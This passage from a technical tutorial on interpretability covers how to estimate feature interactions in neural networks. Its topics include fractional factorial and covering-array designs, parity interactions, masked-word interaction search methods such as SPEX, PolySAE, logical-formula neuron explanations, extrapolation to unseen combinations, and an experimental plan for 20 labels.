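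*x*<sub>G</sub>*x*<sub>M</sub>*x*<sub>S</sub>*x*<sub>E</sub>*x*<sub>H</sub> = +1

These are the versions with one, three or all five of the changes. Since each label is either −1 or +1, multiplying both sides by *x*<sub>G</sub> gives *x*<sub>G</sub> = *x*<sub>M</sub>*x*<sub>S</sub>*x*<sub>E</sub>*x*<sub>H</sub>. The main effect of G and the four-way interaction of the other changes therefore have identical codes in all 16 versions, so the data determine only the sum of the two effects, which are said to be aliased. Likewise, every pairwise interaction is aliased with the three-way interaction of the remaining changes. Sengupta's estimate of 0.0116 for the interaction between G and M could come from that interaction, from the three-way interaction of S, E and H, or from both. Repeating the runs makes the estimate of the sum more precise but doesn't separate the two effects.

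The other 16 combinations would separate the main effect of G from the four-way interaction. In those combinations, *x*<sub>G</sub> = −*x*<sub>M</sub>*x*<sub>S</sub>*x*<sub>E</sub>*x*<sub>H</sub>, so the same calculation gives the main effect minus the interaction. The average of the two results is the main effect, and half their difference is the interaction.

Some subsets are poor choices for studying pairs. The textbook chapter *Fractional factorial designs* examines another set of 16 combinations of five factors, chosen so that the product of only four of the labels, *B*, *C*, *D* and *E*, is +1. The interaction between *B* and *C* is then aliased with the one between *D* and *E*. For 20 features, 512 well-chosen combinations are enough to keep all main effects and pairwise interactions separate.

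Fractional designs save less in interpretability than in Sengupta's experiment, where each combination required training a model. If a model is already trained and a run takes a fraction of a second, 8,000 runs spread over all 32 combinations of five edits estimate every effect about as precisely as 8,000 runs spread over 16 of them, without any aliasing. The theory is more useful for understanding data that someone else collected, because any dataset with missing combinations is an unplanned fractional design. For example, the cells where correctness and self-judgement agree are a half fraction of Lu's two-by-two design.

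### Covering arrays

Covering arrays can be much smaller than fractional designs because their requirement is weaker. In a binary covering array of strength *t*, every set of *t* columns contains each of the 2<sup>*t*</sup> possible patterns of 0 and 1 in at least one row (Kacker, Lei and colleagues, 2011). With 20 features, eight rows are enough to cover all four patterns for every pair of features.

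Software testers use these arrays to find faults that occur only with certain combinations of settings. A tutorial from the US standards agency NIST (2019) contrasts them with orthogonal arrays, in which every combination occurs equally often. A software test usually either passes or fails, so one occurrence of a bad combination can be enough to expose the fault.

Activations are noisy vectors, and the aim is to measure effects rather than to trigger a failure. Eight mean activations can determine at most eight terms, but modelling all pairs of the 20 features takes 211. The rows compared for a given pair may also differ systematically in the other 18 features, so the comparison can pick up their effects too.

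*Imperative Interference* (Mason, 2026) studied 22 removable blocks of instructions in the system prompt of Claude Code, a programming assistant, using a strength-2 covering array, which ensures that each pair of blocks is missing together at least once. In English, removing any single block made Claude Haiku 4.5 follow the instructions less well overall, while in Spanish most removals improved its score. With pairs of blocks removed, the average change in score was −0.116 in English and +0.010 in Spanish. A statistical model of these 22 blocks with all pairwise interactions has 254 terms, and unless the design has at least that many combinations, the estimate for one pair will include effects of other blocks. Covering arrays are better suited to a quick check of steering, such as whether any two of 20 edits produce nonsense when combined.

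### Why pairs can miss everything

Suppose a network adds a vector *v* to the activation when the product of three labels, *abc*, is +1, and subtracts it when the product is −1. Among examples with *a* = *b* = +1, half have *c* = +1 and activation *v*, and half have *c* = −1 and activation −*v*, so the mean is zero. The mean is also zero for every other combination of two labels. All main effects and pairwise interactions are therefore exactly zero, and more data will not change this.

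The argument applies to any number of labels. A product of *m* labels is called an *m*-way parity, and on balanced data no analysis of fewer than *m* labels at a time can detect it. With 20 features there are 184,756 possible ten-way interactions alone. On unbalanced data, a parity shows up in lower-order analyses as an effect of fewer labels. For example, if *c* is +1 in three-quarters of the examples, independently of the other labels, the three-way term looks like an interaction between *a* and *b* with half the term's true length.

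A real model behaves much like this example. In Arora and colleagues' calendar task, knowing any two of the three months doesn't help predict the correct answer. An analysis of pairs would have found the interval between the first two months but missed the model's representation of the answer in later layers.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) notes that the number of possible interactions doubles with each added feature, so learning them is exponentially hard without further assumptions. Researchers usually assume either that interactions have low order, meaning that each involves only a few features, or that they are sparse, meaning that only a few of them are large. Neither assumption implies the other. With 20 features, a single 20-way parity is as sparse as possible but has the highest order, whereas a network in which all 190 pairs interact has low order but isn't sparse.

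### Evidence from masked words

Most of the evidence for these assumptions comes from interactions between the words of a single prompt. Researchers hide some of the words behind a mask and measure how the model's output changes. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, give the example "He is a green hand", where "green hand" means a beginner. Let *v* be the log odds of the correct next token. With all other words masked, the interaction between "green" and "hand" is

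*I* = *v*(both shown) − *v*(only "green") − *v*(only "hand") + *v*(neither)

For larger sets of words, the formula alternates signs over all subsets in the same way. The resulting effects add up exactly to the output for each of the 2<sup>*n*</sup> ways to mask *n* words. This match is exact for any network, for the same reason as in the four-cell formula, so it is not evidence about how a particular network works. The important result is how many of the effects are large.

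Ren, Deng and colleagues found in *Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts* (2023) that most effects were close to zero in small networks trained on tables, text or images. Qin and colleagues found the same in large language models answering multiple-choice questions. The largest 3 to 5% of the effects were enough to reproduce the outputs for all the masked versions with little error. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reports similar results for Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models, using 20 inputs for each combination of model and dataset.

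A sparse description can still have hundreds of terms. For one question with 13 words that can be masked, Qin and colleagues calculate 16,384 effects, made up of AND effects, which require all the words in a set, and OR effects, which require at least one of them. The top 3 to 5% is 490 to 820 effects. Using both kinds also gives twice as many effects as there are outputs to explain, and Qin and colleagues use this freedom to make the description sparser.

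Ren and colleagues give a reason to expect low orders by proving that, in a simplified model of a network, high-order effects are more sensitive to random disturbances, which makes them harder to learn. Label errors affect parities similarly, because an error in any one label reverses the product. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) lists conditions under which interactions must be sparse, but one of them is that the network does not rely on very high orders, so its proof can't be evidence for low orders.

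The large effects also depend on the exact prompt. Qin and colleagues made trivial changes to the text around a question, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". In their case studies, 60 to 80% of the large effects changed sign or changed size by more than a factor of two, even when the model gave the same answer. High-order effects were the least stable. So even if each prompt has a sparse description, there may be no single short list of interactions that covers many prompts.

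### Searching among a thousand inputs

Calculating every effect becomes impossible at around 20 inputs. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, reached about 1,000 by assuming sparsity and using aliasing deliberately. SPEX represents the output as a sum of parities over the masked words, which is the same decomposition as the −1/+1 coding and is called a Fourier transform in this setting. The search has three main steps:

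1. Run the model on a structured set of 256 masks. The 2<sup>*n*</sup> effects fall into 256 groups, and the outputs reveal only the sum of each group, just as Sengupta's 16 versions reveal only the sum of two effects. If few effects are large, many groups will contain only one.
2. Repeat the set after switching a known selection of words between masked and shown. The sign of an effect reverses if the effect involves an odd number of the switched words. Over several such selections, the pattern of reversals identifies the words involved. The selections come from an error-correcting code, so some noise in the pattern does no harm.
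3. Do the same with two other groupings. Effects that share a group in one of them will usually be apart in another, and subtracting those already identified makes the remaining ones easier to find.

For 100 inputs, SPEX takes about 20,000 runs of the model, although there are 79 million possible interactions among up to five inputs. On long inputs, it predicted the outputs for new masks up to 20% better than methods that score each input separately. In one question that required combining facts found among 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was between the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. Kang and colleagues warn that the method can fail if the interactions are not sparse.

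Butler and colleagues cut the number of runs by a factor of ten by further assuming something they had observed, that interactions among many inputs are usually accompanied by interactions among subsets of those inputs. For each of the strongest interactions in 40 examples, they removed one input at a time and checked whether the smaller set was also among the strongest. On average, the smaller set was among the strongest in more than 80% of cases. Their method, ProxySPEX, fits decision trees to the outputs because trees build up interactions one input at a time. About 200 terms were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

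This evidence does not cover the interactions that pairs miss. A pure parity has no simpler interactions accompanying it, so no first split improves a tree's predictions. In simulations, Butler and colleagues confirmed that the trees do worse on sparse functions without this hierarchy. They measured the hierarchy using SPEX descriptions that explained at least 90% of the variation in the output, so the unexplained variation could be less hierarchical.

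Whether interactions are sparse also depends on the coding. The −1/+1 coding needs 1,024 terms for an AND of ten labels but only one for a ten-way parity. In the 0/1 coding, these numbers are reversed. Kang and colleagues prefer parities because noise affects them less. The AND effect of ten words adds and subtracts 1,024 separate outputs, so its noise variance is 1,024 times that of a single output, whereas each parity term averages the outputs.

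### Effects on outputs and on activations

These results concern a single number at the end of the computation, so they can't show that interactions inside the network are sparse. An interaction can be large in the activations and barely affect the answer, as with the two-colour interaction that Shu measured. The output can also contain interactions when the activations are additive, because converting scores to probabilities can create them.

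SPEX also defines a feature differently, as whether a particular word in one prompt is visible, whereas the decompositions of activations use properties such as tense or truth that vary across thousands of prompts. Finding that only a few words interact in one film review therefore doesn't show that tense and sentiment rarely interact.

Butler and colleagues used parts of the network, its attention heads, as the features instead of words, but still measured their effect on the output. They switched off different sets of heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, three layers at a time, and measured its accuracy on history questions. Interactions between heads in the same layer accounted for more of the effect in later layers than in earlier ones. By taking interactions into account, they could remove more heads for the same loss of accuracy.

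Another way to reduce the number of terms is to assume that interactions share a few directions. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou et al., 2026) extends an SAE to rebuild activations from products of two or three features as well as from single features. Learning a separate vector for each of 200 million pairs would be impractical, so PolySAE computes weighted sums of the features (typically 64), squares them, and gives each square its own direction. Every pair of features can then interact, but all the pairwise terms lie in a space of at most 64 dimensions. In GPT-2 Small, this added only 3% to the number of parameters.

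Across four language models, probes on PolySAE features scored about 8% higher on average than probes on ordinary SAE features. The strength of a learned interaction was almost unrelated to how often its features occurred together (*r* = 0.06), so it does not simply measure co-occurrence. But adding feature products left the reconstruction error about the same, so the results don't show that an ordinary SAE misses much of the interaction in activations. It may already have separate features for the important combinations.

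### Logical formulas for single neurons

Instead of estimating many terms, researchers can search for one short description that fits. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, looked for logical formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" that describe when a neuron is active. They studied 512 neurons in an image classifier, using photographs in which annotators had marked 1,105 concepts pixel by pixel. A neuron counted as active on the 0.5% of pixels where its activation was highest. The score of a formula is

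pixels where the neuron is active and the formula is true / pixels where at least one of these holds

The best single label for one neuron, "bullring", scored 0.05. A formula with ten concepts, including baseball fields and tennis courts but not football fields, scored 0.17. On average, allowing up to ten concepts raised the score from 0.059 to 0.099. The relative improvement is large, but the formulas still overlap with only a small part of the neurons' activity. Allowing more concepts can't lower the best score on the images used in the search, so some of the gain may come from fitting those images by chance.

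Mu and Andreas found the formulas by beam search. At each step, they extended the ten best formulas so far with every concept and every logical connective, then kept the best ten of the roughly 33,000 candidates. This takes far less computation than trying every formula, since 1,198 concepts and three connectives give about 15 billion formulas with three concepts. Even so, a beam search that kept five formulas took 99 minutes per neuron on a concept set of this size in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025). A layer of 512 neurons would take about 35 days on the same hardware. Searches that first estimate which formulas are worth scoring took about two minutes per neuron.

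Beam search can also discard the start of the best formula too early. La Rosa and Gilpin developed an algorithm that always finds the best formula under the usual restrictions, in about the same time as plain beam search. Beam search returned a different formula for 9% of neurons in one network, 23% in another and 39% in a third. The differences in score were small. For the neurons in the first network on which the two methods disagreed, the average score was 0.073 for beam search and 0.077 for the best formulas.

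The wording of a formula can mislead even when its score is the best possible. Beam search described one neuron as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms. The formula "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit" doesn't suggest this, yet it has exactly the same score. The two formulas differ only for ball pits in dining rooms, and the dataset contains none, so it can't be used to choose between them.

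### Combinations that never occur

To say anything about an empty cell, an analyst has to assume that some interaction is zero. Suppose the four-cell example had no negative fantasy sentences. If sentiment and subject matter don't interact, the missing mean is

*h*(−1,−1) = *h*(+1,−1) + *h*(−1,+1) − *h*(+1,+1)

With the numbers used before, this gives (1, −2, −3) + (−1, 2, −3) − (1, 2, 3) = (−1, −2, −9). The true mean is (−1, −2, 3), so the prediction is wrong by (0, 0, 12), which is four times the interaction term. The analyst could not have detected this error from the other three cells. With three labels and one missing cell, the analyst can estimate the pairwise interactions from the other seven cells and needs to assume only that the three-way term is zero. If that term is not zero, the prediction will be wrong by eight times its value.

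Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, prove a similar limit for kernel models, which predict new cases from their similarity to training examples. They assume that the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many components the inputs share, so a red circle is as similar to a blue circle as to a red square. The response to a new combination is then a sum of values for the parts and partial combinations that occurred in training. For inputs with two components, this sum is the additive prediction above. For inputs with three, it can also include values for any pairs that occurred in training.

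Models may fail even when such a sum could give the right answer. In one task, a model had to add two numbers between −4 and 4, but training included only pairs in which at least one number was 0. With a representation that gave a weight of 0.4 to each number and 0.2 to the specific pair, the model fit the training examples perfectly but predicted only two-thirds of the correct sum for new pairs. Its fit relied partly on the pair-specific part of the representation, which did not carry over to new pairs. If training instead includes every pair with at least one number from a set of three, the formula gives 86% of the correct sum.

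In another task, a context label determined which of two features decided the category. Sometimes the two features indicated different categories. When the training data left out all conflicts of one kind, the context label alone predicted two-thirds of the training answers. Image networks trained with ordinary methods, including a vision transformer, did worse than chance on the missing conflicts. Leaving out fewer combinations largely solved the problem.

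This theory describes what a model learns from incomplete data, and it applies most directly to the analyst's own probes. A probe trained without some combination has to treat that combination as a sum of parts that appeared in its training data, even if the network represents it differently. The deep networks in the experiments followed the theory only approximately, and Lippl and Stachenfeld did not test large language models. If the analyst can produce a combination, a few dozen real examples of it are better evidence than any extrapolation.

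### A plan for 20 labels

Suppose an analyst has 20 labels with two values each, and a budget of 40,000 generated sentences and 16,000 runs with edited activations. For the numbers below, we assume that the scatter within cells is 100 units of squared length.

The 20 labels for each sentence are best drawn independently at random. A language model then writes a sentence that fits them, and a second model checks the result. Before looking at any activations, the researcher counts the sentences with each of the four label combinations for each of the 190 pairs of features. If a combination is impossible or the generator keeps failing to produce it, the researcher lists that interaction as unknown.

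The pairs can be screened with 20,000 sentences by fitting the 211 terms by regression and correcting their lengths for noise. Noise adds only about 0.005 units to each squared length, so many trivial interactions will be statistically significant, and size is a more useful criterion. The screen keeps a pair if its interaction is reliably different from zero after allowing for 190 tests and is at least a third as long as the shorter of the two main effects. At that ratio, the conditional directions of the feature with the shorter main effect have a cosine of about 0.8 if that main effect and the interaction are at right angles. If the shorter main effect has a squared length of 1 unit, the threshold for the interaction's squared length is 0.11 units, about 22 times the noise. A pair that includes a feature with almost no main effect will pass the size test easily, as it should, because averaging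 may have hidden that feature's effect.

A set of 10,000 sentences can be used to check for interactions among three or more features. The generator writes two unrelated sentences for each of 5,000 combinations of all 20 labels. Subtracting the prediction of the 211 terms from each activation leaves a remainder, and the dot product of the two remainders is averaged over the 5,000 combinations. Scatter averages out, so the mean estimates the total squared length of all interactions among three or more features, including parities. If the scatter is spread evenly over 100 directions, the standard error is about 0.14 units. The result doesn't identify the interactions, but it shows whether stopping at pairs was reasonable. The two sentences must not share names or phrases, since anything unlabelled that they have in common will look like a high-order interaction. A large total may therefore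 come from a missing label, which is worth considering before testing 1,140 triples.

The analyst should use the last 10,000 sentences, written by a different generator on different topics, to re-estimate only the 12 pairs that passed the screen. The screen favours pairs whose estimates were inflated by error, so the largest of the 190 original estimates are usually too large. The analyst needs to allow for only 12 tests at this stage. A confirmed interaction should still exceed the size threshold and point in nearly the same direction as before.

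Each of the five strongest interaction terms can be removed or left in place, which gives 32 combinations. The experiment runs 250 prompts for each combination, or 8,000 in total, and uses the other 8,000 runs to subtract random vectors of the same lengths. Every estimate then uses all 8,000 edited runs, and no effects are aliased. Results are reported separately for each cell and kind of prompt. If accuracy falls only when two terms are both missing, each was probably a backup for the other. If no removal changes the answers more than the random vectors do, the model probably doesn't rely on these interactions at that layer and position.
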